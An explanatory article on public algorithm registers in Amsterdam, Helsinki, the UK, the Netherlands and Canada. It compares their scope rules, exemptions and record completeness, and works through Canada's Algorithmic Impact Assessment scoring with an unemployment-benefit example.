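# Public algorithm registers: what they have revealed and whether they could cover frontier AI

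## What a public algorithm register is and who keeps one

A public algorithm register is a published list in which a government body describes the algorithmic or AI systems it uses, with one record for each system. Cities, single agencies and national governments keep such lists, usually as searchable websites. The systems range from smart traffic lights to models that select tax returns for checking. A 2024 report for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum, counted 69 active lists worldwide. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) repeats that figure in its review of the field.

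Amsterdam's civil servants, for example, have a generative AI assistant by the name of ChatAmsterdam. The city's record for it on the Dutch national site, Algorithm Register's *ChatAmsterdam*, includes these fields:

| Field | What the city entered |
|---|---|
| Description | Generative AI assistant for municipal staff, meant to teach them about AI and let them use it safely |
| Publication category | Other algorithms |
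| Impact assessment | DPIA, The Ethical Guide |
| Status | In use |
| Begin date | November 2024 |
| Contact | A city mailbox for questions about algorithms |
| Link to source registration | An internal repository, open only to city employees |
| Last change | 10 September 2025 |

"Other algorithms" covers systems that are neither high-risk under the EU's AI Act nor "impactful" as the Dutch government defines it. A DPIA is a data protection impact assessment, the privacy review that European law requires before risky uses of personal data. The Ethical Guide is apparently Amsterdam's own information sheet on responsible use. Free-text fields then describe the system's purpose, data and technical workings. A resident can learn from the entry that the tool exists, how long staff have had it, that somebody reviewed its effect on privacy, and where to write. The entry doesn't include the review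 itself, and the link to the source leads to a page that only staff can open.

Some records give more detail. In its *Parking chatbot* record, the City of Helsinki names the supplier (IBM) and the product, states that it deletes conversation logs after six months, and acknowledges that wrong advice from the chatbot could lead to a parking fine. It also explains how the driver can make a claim if that happens.

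### Documents that resemble a register

An algorithm register is most similar to an impact assessment, which officials complete before they deploy a system to estimate what harm it could do. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) is a questionnaire with 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation, and the answers determine the system's impact level (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*). A register record may name an assessment without containing it. When Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital-rights group, studied the ten largest Dutch municipalities, it could look up algorithms in the national register but had to file a freedom-of-information request for the assessments. Eight of the ten municipalities missed the legal deadline for a decision.

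A person who files such a request has to know or guess that a document exists, and the agency answers only that request. With a register, the agency publishes the information before anyone asks.

A yearly inventory differs from a register mainly in timing, because officials in principle update a register whenever a system changes. In practice the difference can be slight, and an inventory entry is a record in the sense used above. New York City agencies report their algorithmic tools once a year under a 2021 local law, and the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) is the fourth such report. US federal agencies also publish a yearly list, the US federal inventory.

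Australian federal agencies publish agency-wide transparency statements, each a single document about how the agency approaches AI in general. A statement can say that a department uses AI for office work without naming any of the systems. Australia also has a library of individual use cases, but only members can open it, so Das and Guha (2026) could not include it in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*.

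People also can't learn from a register whether a system played a part in their own case. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations (2025) explained in a letter to parliament that registers and privacy statements give general information. A decision letter has to mention an automated risk selection if the selection led to a check and then to the decision, and it can link to the register. The ministry doubted that every agency could also explain to each person why the system had picked them.

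### Why governments set them up

Much of the motive for public registers came from two scandals. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and made them repay large sums. A risk-scoring model had helped choose whose claims officials examined. In Britain, an algorithm used to estimate school grades in 2020, when the pandemic stopped exams, favoured pupils at private schools over those at publicly funded ones. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, presents the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template and public repository for records, as the government's answer to such cases. It argues that early disclosure could have reduced some of the damage, which is plausible, but it gives no example of this happening.

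Officials usually give trust as the first aim of a register. In Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026), an Amsterdam official says that "secrecy breeds distrust" and that citizens cannot challenge a decision if they do not know how the government reached it. A ministry official quoted there expects registers to make agencies more accountable and to give regulators a starting point. City of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence register lets you see how Helsinki is augmenting services* is more upbeat and is aimed at people curious about AI's "benefits and opportunities".

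In a 2020 editorial, *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers as a way for cities to treat AI like their other services, open to inspection and worthy of residents' trust. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, researchers who had studied digital welfare states, objected that the cities had listed "largely uncontentious" uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing, according to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026). Cath and Jansen argued that applauding a register merely for existing encourages "ethics theater", a show of oversight with little substance.

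The objection fits Helsinki better than Amsterdam. Helsinki listed chatbots and a library system at launch and still lists them. Amsterdam's first records included an algorithm that ranked reports of illegal holiday rentals for investigation, and the city later added Smart Check, a tool that helped staff decide which welfare applications to investigate. Amsterdam's register now lists both as "out of use". These two records don't show whether Amsterdam left out other sensitive systems.

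### Who runs each register, and who has to take part

| Register | Start | Kept by | Must agencies take part? | Penalty for staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's published AIAs | 2019 | Federal departments, under Treasury Board rules | Yes, for automated decision systems | At the Treasury Board's discretion |
| Amsterdam | September 2020 | The city, since 2025 on the national site | No | None |
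| Helsinki | September 2020 | The city | No | None |
| UK's ATRS | November 2021 | Government Digital Service | Central government, from 2024 | None |
| Dutch national register | December 2022 | Ministry of the Interior | No | None |
| Canada's AI Register | November 2025 | Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat | No duty in the Directive | None known |

The oldest entry is a register only in a loose sense. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) and publish the results before a system goes into production, and to update it when the system's functions or scope change. The duty covers administrative decisions, such as those on benefits, permits and entry to the country, so the published AIAs list only the systems used for such decisions. The Treasury Board can choose a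 suitable measure if a department does not comply, but checking for compliance seems to have been weaker. The Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposes that a senior official sign a compliance report for each system and that the Secretariat publish a yearly summary, to "increase and verify" compliance.

Amsterdam and Helsinki voluntarily opened their registers together in late September 2020, using software from the Finnish company Saidot. Dutch government publicity dates Amsterdam's register to 2019, but the press reports of its launch are from September 2020.

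Britain's central government published the ATRS in November 2021 and at first let agencies choose whether to use it. Peljto and colleagues say it became compulsory in 2024, while the OECD article says 2025, perhaps because the policy specifying which bodies and tools it covers appeared only in December 2024. According to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, the ATRS is mandatory for all government departments and for arm's-length bodies that deliver public services or deal directly with the public. It is recommended for the wider public sector, including local councils. The requirement is set by government policy rather than statute, and there is no fine for failing to comply.

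The Dutch national register followed a motion by the member of parliament Jesse Klaver. Parliament later asked whether the law should require agencies to register their algorithms. In September 2025 the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations (2025) replied that the time was "not (yet)" right for a legal duty, and pointed to audits and to the departments' promises to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. In October 2025 the government told parliament that central government would also register its risk-selection algorithms by the end of 2026. The Dutch government's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026), a letter to parliament from July 2026, repeats the 2026 deadline and adds that agencies may withhold details that fraudsters could exploit.

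A promise to register algorithms does not ensure that an agency will do so. *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), a news-agency report carried by Dagblad010 on 5 December 2026, shows that the Dutch benefits agency, which pays the childcare benefit at the centre of the scandal, had still not registered one of its algorithms. The agency has used it since 2022 to find parents who may have to pay back a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them help. The national audit office found serious flaws in the algorithm in May 2025.

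Canada's AI Register lists 409 federal systems. It is the newest of the six and is separate from the AIAs. The Directive requires departments to publish their assessments, and a department can fully meet that requirement without filing a record in the AI Register.

Registers are usually voluntary. Das and Guha cite an OECD survey of 36 countries in which 35 used AI somewhere in government, ten had repositories that agencies could choose to contribute to, and three had mandatory ones. Making a register mandatory doesn't guarantee that its data is complete or accurate. The US Government Accountability Office found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 mandatory federal inventories it reviewed, according to *Palimpsestic Accountability*. The EU's AI Act goes further than any of these policies by establishing in law a public database of high-risk systems, though it puts systems for policing,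 migration, asylum and border control in a section closed to the public.

### Amsterdam and Helsinki today

Amsterdam merged its separate register site into the national register on 1 January 2025, partly to save on running costs. The city had started with three records. Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam* listed 61 in April 2026, and Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) listed 69 on 5 June 2026, out of 1,450 from 513 participating organisations. The city may have added eight records that spring, or the two pages may count differently. Nearly all the records on the April list were last changed between 9 and 17 September 2025, and none were changed later, which looks like one big clean-up rather than steady maintenance.

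Helsinki still runs its own site. City of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence systems of Helsinki* held nine records in September 2026, up from the five that The Next Web's *Amsterdam and Helsinki become first cities to launch AI registers* reported at the launch. Eight describe chatbots, one of them out of service, and the ninth describes the system that moves books between the city's libraries. The city says the site shows all the AI it uses and is constantly updated, but the records have no dates, so readers cannot check how often they are updated. Somebody probably edited the site between August 2025 and September 2026, because the September 2026 list has a notice that one chatbot was withdrawn, while an August 2025 copy of that chatbot's record, City of Helsinki's *Helsinki chatbot*, does not.

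Records also disappear from Helsinki's register. IPSO's *City of Helsinki AI Register*, a 2021 entry in an online catalogue of public services, lists a maternity clinic chatbot and a health centre chatbot that are no longer on the register. The city seems to have merged both into a newer health and social services chatbot. Amsterdam keeps records of retired systems and marks them as retired.

### Three questions to put to a register

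A register's coverage is the share of systems in use that appear in it. Coverage depends on the scope rule, which determines which systems an agency must register, and on whether the agency complies. It is hard to measure because it requires a count of the systems in use, and where agencies have no such count, outsiders can only estimate.

Completion is the share of a record's fields that the agency has filled in. Das and Guha distinguish two reasons information may be missing. A structural omission occurs when the register has no field for the information. The Dutch template, for example, has no separate field for training data, so it doesn't prompt Amsterdam to state what data was used to train the model behind ChatAmsterdam. A reporting omission occurs when the agency leaves an existing field empty. Amsterdam uses a system that automatically compares faces when certain newcomers register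 with the city. It classes the system as impactful, but the impact assessment field in the record reads "Field not filled in."

Completion rates alone can mislead because registers have different numbers of fields. Das and Guha compared registers against a common set of 23 fields. The US federal inventory had 21 of them, and agencies filled in 54.9% on average, or more than eleven per record. Argentina's list was 100% complete but had only five. A register can also have incomplete records and leave algorithms out. In October 2026, *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek*, an article in the Dutch municipal trade publication Gemeente.nu, described records in the national register as incomplete and the algorithms that municipalities buy in as a blind spot.

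Das and Guha's scheme covers only what a register makes visible, so evidence of who has used the records has to come from newspaper investigations, academic studies and court cases. The Dutch ministry wrote in September 2025 that it had built the national register mainly for citizens, but that the register increasingly serves other public bodies, regulators and researchers.

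## Deciding which systems must be registered

Before filling in a record, an agency applies the register's scope rule to decide whether the system needs one. These rules differ a good deal between countries. Britain requires a record for a website chatbot that points people to the right page, the Netherlands makes one optional, and Canada's Directive does not cover such a chatbot.

### The rules as written

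The first British rule was tentative. Data in Government's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2021) called the choice of tools a "prominent challenge". It gave priority to tools that dealt directly with the public, and to tools that met certain technical specifications, had potential public effects and had an impact on decisions. The current rule has no technical threshold. Under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), a central government body must publish a record for any algorithmic tool that meets at least one of two tests:

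- it has "a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect", or
- it interacts directly with the general public.

The policy defines an algorithmic tool as any product that uses complex algorithms to help with a particular problem, so the term covers statistical models as well as AI. A tool has significant influence if it "meaningfully assists, supplements, or fully automates" the process, and the policy gives triage and scoring as examples. A process has public effect if it has an impact on members of the public, for instance on their rights or their eligibility for a programme. The rule concerns decisions about particular people, organisations or groups, so a model that forecasts overall demand for a service normally does not have to be registered.

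Whether a tool must be registered depends more on its use than on its technology. Software that turns handwriting into text is out of scope in an archive but in scope if a department uses it to read paper application forms, because applicants with unusual handwriting might then do worse.

Canada's Directive covers any system, simple statistical models included, that helps a department make an administrative decision or assess a client for one. Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* breaks this down into five conditions, and a system must meet all of them:

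- a federal department uses it
- the department developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified it since then
- it plays a part in an administrative decision
- it replaces or assists human judgment
- it is in production

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat defines an administrative decision as one that an authorised official makes under legal powers and that "affects legal rights, privileges or interests". The Directive covers systems that make the final decision and those that only produce a score, recommendation or summary that an officer sees while deciding. It also covers systems that follow fixed rules, not just AI. But a system that only applies a legal requirement, such as a minimum age of 18, is not covered because it does not replace anyone's judgment.

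Clients include federal employees, and the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* extended the Directive to internal services such as hiring and security screening. The Directive covers about 97 institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces or officers who answer to Parliament, such as the Auditor General.

The Dutch national register sorts records into three publication categories, which Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (2024), the interior ministry's manual for completing records, sets out:

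- Category A is for high-risk AI systems as the EU's AI Act defines them.
- Category B is for "impactful algorithms".
- Category C is for other algorithms.

*IAMA* (2026), a Dutch government form for assessing effects on human rights, lists direct legal consequences for people as the first criterion in the official definition of an impactful algorithm. Algorithm Register's *About algorithms* also counts algorithms that the government uses to classify people, even for a benign purpose such as finding those who qualify for help. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken, the economics ministry, had two records in category A, ten in B and nine in C, the category for records that agencies publish for what the ministry calls "other reasons".

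The pressure to publish also varies by category. The agriculture ministry, the Ministerie van LNV, committed to registering all its high-risk systems in 2025 but only as many impactful algorithms as it could. A motion in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, then called for every department to produce a plan for registering category B and stated that risk-selection algorithms belong in that category. A draft law posted on Internetconsultatie.nl, the government's consultation site, would create a duty to publish. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems have been pushed back, and the date for stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027 in the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026).

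Amsterdam now publishes under the national categories. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check and the holiday rental algorithm as impactful, and it lists a system that updates the city's list of lampposts and a sensor that recognises types of street noise as "other". So Amsterdam publishes a fair number of systems that the national guidance would let it leave out. Helsinki has the simplest stated rule, which is to list all the AI it uses.

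### Three systems under five rules

The table assumes that the rule covers the agency, and that the tool is new and already in use.

| | Model that flags benefit claims for fraud checks | Public chatbot that directs people to web pages | Tool that only ranks which cases staff open first |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK's ATRS | In | In | In if the ranking could affect decisions |
| Canada's Directive | In | Out | In, unless it only applies rules set by law |
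| Dutch national register | Category A or B | Probably C, so optional | B if it selects people by risk, otherwise unclear |
| Amsterdam | Impactful, like Smart Check | Probably "other" | Impactful, if treated like the holiday rental algorithm |
| Helsinki | In, if it counts as AI | In | In, if it counts as AI |

Every rule covers the fraud model, although the details vary. Canada's guide lists a system that estimates the probability of fraud as an example of what is in scope, and it treats opening an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision in its own right. In the Netherlands, a letter to the Tweede Kamer reports that UWV, which pays unemployment benefit, puts both of its selection algorithms in category B. SVB, which pays state pensions, puts one of its two risk-selection algorithms in category A and the other in B. The models may differ, or the agencies may interpret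 the categories differently.

Whether a system must be registered can depend as much on the agency using it as on the model. A British council that used the fraud model on housing benefit claims would not have to register it, because the ATRS is only recommended for local government. Canada's tax agency could run a similar model without an assessment, while its British counterpart, HM Revenue and Customs, was in the first group of bodies that had to use the ATRS.

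Canada and Britain treat some chatbots differently because only Canada's rule depends on a decision. The Government of Canada lists a chatbot that directs people to government websites as out of scope because it decides nothing, while one that recommends a course of action to an officer is in scope. This makes sense for a Directive about fair decisions, but it misses one kind of harm. If the public chatbot wrongly tells somebody that they don't qualify for a benefit, they may never apply, leaving no decision for the Directive to cover. The British rule covers this chatbot because it interacts directly with the public, so nobody has to prove an effect on a decision.

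The ranking tool is the hardest case. The UK policy names triage as a form of significant influence, but one of its examples, a tool that scores the complexity of a case and assigns a caseworker accordingly, is in scope only "if assessment determines that how this is done could create an impact" on the decision. Canada's guide is firmer. It covers sorting applications by complexity when a machine has set the criteria, but not when the sorting follows legal rules that need no interpretation, such as those based on age or province of residence. Under the Dutch rule, coverage depends largely on whether ranking people counts as classifying them.

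### What each choice costs

Helsinki has promised to list all its AI, so officials don't have to decide which systems are important. This is manageable with nine records, but a national government would face far more work. The British guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), estimates that writing one record takes about three to five hours once the team has the information. The team may first have to get that information from suppliers, and then have lawyers and senior managers clear the record. Readers of a complete list would also have to search through minor systems, such as those for lampposts, to find the welfare models. The Dutch categories help with this if agencies apply them consistently. One Dutch municipality classes Microsoft Copilot, an office assistant, as impactful in the Algorithm Register, while the UK policy excludes civil servants' ad hoc use of Copilot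 to summarise meetings.

A rule that covers all AI also requires officials to decide what counts as AI. A hand-written points system can select the same people for a fraud check as a trained model, and Canada's Directive covers both. Workshop notes released by the Dutch province of Zuid-Holland under the freedom-of-information law suggest criteria for registration that do not depend on how sophisticated the software is. They include the use of identity characteristics as variables, profiling for criminal behaviour, and the fact that few people know about the process.

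Even counting systems is difficult. The Ministerie van LNV told parliament that its view of what counts as one algorithm kept changing, which left it unsure how many it had. In Britain, several models inside one digital tool can share a record, while the Dutch standard requires a separate record from each organisation that uses the same algorithm. The number of records may therefore be a poor measure of how much automation a government uses.

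In all three countries, it is mainly the agency running a system that decides whether the rule covers it. Each British department has a single point of contact who maps its tools and sees that teams write the records. Dutch ministers told the Tweede Kamer that public bodies are responsible for drawing up and managing a register. The practical argument for this is strong, since a central office can't know every tool in every team. But it leaves agencies to judge their own obligations. The Dutch health ministry (VWS) reported that six of its associated bodies used no algorithms within the register's scope. That is easy to believe of the advisory council on sport, but the six also included CAK, which collects patients' contributions to the cost of long-term care, and an outsider might want to see the reasoning in that case.

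Britain checks some systems centrally through its controls on technology spending. According to *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), a department that wants approval for certain high-risk or closely controlled spending must explain how it will meet the ATRS commitment. A department that answers "no" must explain why, but its request isn't automatically rejected. The check applies only when a department requests spending approval, so it could easily miss a model that the department's own analysts build with software they already have.

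Canada's assessments are due before production, and a small pilot counts as production if its results feed into decisions about real clients. The Directive excludes "systems operating in test environments", which a department might stretch to cover such a pilot. *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (Government of Canada, 2024) proposed narrowing the exclusion to systems used solely for research and experimentation. The British duty also begins at the pilot stage, but the policy gives no deadline for publishing, so people may learn of a tool only after it has affected them. The British guidance encourages teams to start drafting the record at the design stage and keep the draft internal. Publishing at that point would give the public more time to object, but some records would describe tools that later change or never launch.

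Canada's Directive also does not cover systems from before April 2020 until a department significantly modifies them. Routine maintenance does not count as a significant modification, nor does retraining that leaves a system's analytical capabilities much the same. The oldest systems, which a department may understand least, can therefore go without an assessment for years. The Dutch standard does not require agencies to list systems that are in development or out of use. British teams, by contrast, must update the record of a retired tool and mark it as retired.

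### Exemptions for policing, security and trade secrets

British exemptions follow the logic of the Freedom of Information Act. Officials imagine that somebody has requested a full record of the tool under the Act. They publish what they would release, and they remove or describe more generally what they would black out. They publish nothing only if they would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists. For a field that they withhold completely, the policy recommends an entry such as "EXEMPT: National security", so that readers know that something was withheld. The mandatory ATRS does not cover bodies outside the Act, which include the intelligence agencies.

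Police forces are also exempt. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in its *Response* to an information request that forces are operationally independent and have no duty to use the ATRS. Forces had submitted two records, one for DARAT, a domestic abuse risk tool at Hampshire and Thames Valley Police, and one for an analysis of sexual convictions at West Midlands Police. Forces can have good reasons to hide details of a live investigation tool, but this exemption depends on who runs the tool, regardless of what it does.

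Canada leaves national security systems out of the Directive but encourages departments to follow as much of it as they safely can. According to the guide, departments can sometimes publish assessments even for these systems, because the questionnaire avoids sensitive details. The tax agency's exclusion comes instead from its founding statute, and nobody had to show that secrecy about its systems was necessary.

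The UK policy makes less allowance for suppliers' trade secrets. Companies that sell tools affecting the public "should be comfortable with this level of transparency", and departments should make that clear when they invite bids. Canada's Directive adds a safeguard that does not depend on publication, so auditors can examine a company's code without competitors seeing it. A department that uses proprietary software must obtain every released version, and the government keeps the right to test the software and to authorise outside audits.

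### How a tool that only "supports" staff can escape

British data protection law has a much narrower test than any of these registers. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated only when no person has played a meaningful part in it. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the UK's data regulator doesn't accept token oversight, so the official must understand the basis of the output and have real authority to override it. Even an official who meets this standard controls only the cases they receive.

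Suppose 1,000 people claim a benefit, 500 in the north of a city and 500 in the south. In both districts, one claim in twenty contains an error. Staff have time to check 100 claims. A tool ranks the claims, and 80 of the first 100 come from the north, so a northern claimant has a 16% chance of being checked and a southern claimant 4%. If the tool is no better than chance at finding errors within each district, staff will find about four errors in the north and one in the south. They may judge every claim fairly and still produce figures that make northerners look four times as careless. If the department then trains the tool on those figures, the imbalance could grow.

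The effect of ranking cases depends on whether some wait a long time or are never opened. If staff open every case the same day and treat them all alike, the ranking changes little, and a register entry for it would be of little use to anyone. A scope rule could include a test for long waits and unopened cases, which officials could apply using their own case data.

The existing rules leave more to interpretation. A British department can conclude that its ranking tool manages workloads and has no impact on decisions. A Canadian department can describe the sorting as clerical, or as the plain application of legal rules. A Dutch agency can say that a place in a queue has no direct legal consequences. Any of these descriptions may be accurate, but they are also convenient, because registering a system takes several hours of work and a round of clearances and, according to the British guidance,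 may attract media attention. US agencies have a similar incentive not to classify a use as high-impact, because they would then have to answer extra questions about it.

Some agencies do register ranking tools. Amsterdam listed its holiday rental algorithm although staff still investigated the reports themselves. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency published a record for a tool that helps it decide which garages to visit first to check that they carry out the annual vehicle test properly. Agencies that decided not to register such tools are much harder to find, because neither the UK policy nor the Canadian guide requires a department to publish which tools it has ruled out or why.

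## Scoring a system with Canada's impact assessment

If a Canadian department decides that the Directive covers its system, it must then score the system. A team completes the AIA at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and the department publishes the second version. The score puts the system in one of four impact levels, and the level determines many of the safeguards the department must provide.

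### How the answers become a level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's current page, dated 28 May 2026, sorts the questions into eight areas:

| Area | Main topics | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, the people served, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| System | Capabilities, who built it, who is accountable | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether staff can explain it, whether it keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
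| Decision | The kind of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health, income and the environment, and whether they can be reversed | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, sources, security | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | Who the team spoke to and what they said | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation | Data quality, audit trails, appeals, privacy | 37 | 67 |
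| **Mitigation score** | | **41** | **77** |

Call the raw impact score R and the mitigation score M. The current score S depends on whether M reaches 80% of its maximum:

- If M is 61 or less, S = R.
- If M is 62 or more, S = 0.85 × R.

The impact percentage is 100 × S ÷ 169, where S is the score. Level I runs from 0% to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75% and Level IV from 76% to 100%. The page gives no rounding rule, so it is unclear whether a score of 43, which is 25.4%, falls in Level I or Level II.

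A system gets either the full 15% reduction or none, and the reduction changes the level only for systems slightly above a boundary between levels. A raw score of 48 (28%) falls to 40.8 (24%), which moves the system from Level II to Level I. A raw score of 60 (36%) falls to 51 (30%) and stays in Level II.

The weights are open to question. A system that scored the maximum on all 20 impact questions and nothing elsewhere would have 52 points, or 31%, which is Level II. The data questions are worth slightly more in total. Full marks in every area except data come to 114 points, or 67%, so no system can reach Level IV without at least 15 points for its data. A very harmful system would probably score points in several areas, but the total still depends as much on how a system handles data as on what it does to people.

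A team that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it is unsure about, but for risk questions not knowing counts as low risk.

### What each level requires

The table follows the 2023 text of the Directive, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has since amended.

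| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice wherever clients use the service | Same, plus a published description of the system | As Level III |
| Explanation | General explanation of common results, published | Given to the client with any refusal or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
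| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with a check that staff took them |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board |

From Level II, the department must also complete a Gender-based Analysis Plus, which examines how effects differ by gender, age, disability and other characteristics. The department can replace the peer review by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. Other duties at every level include testing for bias, monitoring results and telling clients how to challenge a decision.

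### A worked example from unemployment benefits

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* cover a model for Employment Insurance, the federal unemployment benefit. New information requires officials to recalculate claims about 300,000 times a year. The model sorts a backlog of old recalculations by whether they would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The programme can then close those in the last group without an officer's review, apart from random checks.

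The department used an earlier version of the questionnaire. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's page for that version, the maximum was 126 points for risk and 46 for mitigation. The model's 30 risk points came from four areas:

- **Project, 2 points:** without the system, the service would be slow or inefficient.
- **Decision, 1 point:** it concerns social assistance.
- **Impact, 9 points:** 2 for partial automation, and 1 for each of seven questions on which the department chose the mildest answer.
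- **Data, 18 points:** 4 each for using personal information, drawing on several sources and connecting to other IT systems, 2 for using people's information in decisions about them, and 4 single points.

The mitigation score was 29, or 63% of the maximum. A reduction required a mitigation score of 37, so the current score stayed at 30 out of 126. That is 23.8%, which puts the model in Level I.

Two of the answers are easy to dispute. In one, the department rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact". Yet it also reported that the model identifies unchanged claims accurately 90% of the time. In the worst case it described, the model would label a claim as unchanged when the person was due a higher benefit. That person could lose the money unless a random check caught the mistake or they asked about their file. Changing the rating to "moderate impact" would add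 one point, if the economic question uses the same scale as the health question.

The department also answered "no" when asked whether its clients, who are people claiming unemployment benefits, were particularly vulnerable. Public Services and Procurement Canada answered "yes" to the same question in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)*, which used the same version, and that answer added three points. Its assessment covers an AI assistant for staff who fix pay errors, and the clients include federal employees affected by the failures of the Phoenix pay system.

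| Answers | Score | Share of 126 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 30 | 23.8% | I |
| Economic effect changed to "moderate" | 31 | 24.6% | I |
| Clients changed to "vulnerable" | 33 | 26.2% | II |
| Both changed | 34 | 27.0% | II |

A single "yes" answer would therefore have required an expert review, a notice to claimants, a Gender-based Analysis Plus and individual explanations for refusals. The department could also have returned to Level I by improving its safeguards. With both answers changed, eight more mitigation points would have qualified the department for the reduction and lowered its score to 28.9, or 23%. The reduction rewards good practice, but it also lets a department avoid an expert review by reporting enough safeguards of its own.

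The pay assistant's level was less sensitive to single answers. Its raw score was 54 and its mitigation score was 38, so the reduction lowered its final score to 46. In another version of the assessment, Public Services and Procurement Canada reported a mitigation score of 37, the lowest that earns the reduction. The system is in Level II either way.

### What published assessments contain

The department filled six of the unemployment assessment's many free-text fields with the same paragraph about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload. In two of the six, it was supposed to explain why the model would have little effect on people's rights and on their equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy. It also wrote that there were no trade-offs between clients and the programme. Its answer on economic effects is much more useful because it gives an error rate and a worst case.

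Public Services and Procurement Canada wrote longer answers and gave an example of the assistant comparing an employee's salary with the collective agreement. But it rated the effect on health and well-being as "moderate" because compensation staff would have less dull work. This counted a benefit to its own staff as a risk and added a point to the total.

Both departments earned a mitigation point for using information in a closed system, which the questionnaire defines as one with no connections to the internet, an intranet or any other system. But both had also said their system connects to other IT systems. A simple automatic check could catch contradictions like this.

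In *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, an August 2024 article for the World Privacy Forum, Kaye counted 22 published AIAs, nearly half of them from the immigration department. Treasury Board officials told Kaye that the assessments varied in quality but had improved. IT departments often wrote the early ones, and the officials thought the results were better when lawyers and subject specialists took part. Neither this article nor the Treasury Board's count of five AIAs in 2022 breaks down the total by impact level. The two assessments examined here scored well short of Level III, the level at which a person has to make the final decision.

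Peer reviews are difficult to trace. Since 2023, departments have had to publish the full review or a plain-language summary before launch, but the questionnaire has no field for a link to it, so somebody reading a Level II assessment can't tell whether an expert has looked at the system. Other supporting documents have been scarce too. Kaye reports that immigration lawyers had asked for the department's Gender-based Analysis Plus reports with little success, and that one lawyer was surprised when the department published the report for a work-permit tool.

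Departments have also released some AIAs only after the system was running, as Bitar, Hall and Deshaies acknowledge in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*. The review doesn't give the number of late AIAs or the length of the delays. The Open Government Portal lists when a department released an assessment but not when the system went live, so outsiders can't easily work out the delay. The pay assistant's assessment gives the tool's phase as "Design" but reports that it had already cut the time staff spent on certain backlog cases by an average of 22%, so staff had evidently been trying it on real cases.

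### How the Treasury Board has revised the rules

The Directive originally called for a review every six months. The changes from the first review took more than 18 months to finalise, and Bitar and colleagues, who worked on the policy at the Secretariat, complained that constant reviewing left less time to help departments follow the rules. Reviews now take place every two years.

Their own 2022 review was the most critical. Besides the late releases, they found that departments had no duty to publish peer reviews, that the Directive required a "meaningful explanation" of decisions without defining one, and that the Secretariat had never taken disciplinary action under the Directive. The April 2023 amendments dealt with all but the last of these problems. Departments now had to publish the AIA and the peer review before launch, and the Directive listed what an explanation must cover, including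 the system's role, the data and the main factors behind the decision. The review had recommended a list along the lines of a French law.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) covered compliance and the AIA's questions, and proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve each AIA. It also suggested a list of unacceptable uses, such as police action based only on a predicted probability of crime. The list would be a significant addition because even the highest AIA score doesn't rule a system out. The Government of Canada's proposed wording would require peer reviewers to examine the AIA as well as the system, and departments to record complaints and the times staff override the system.

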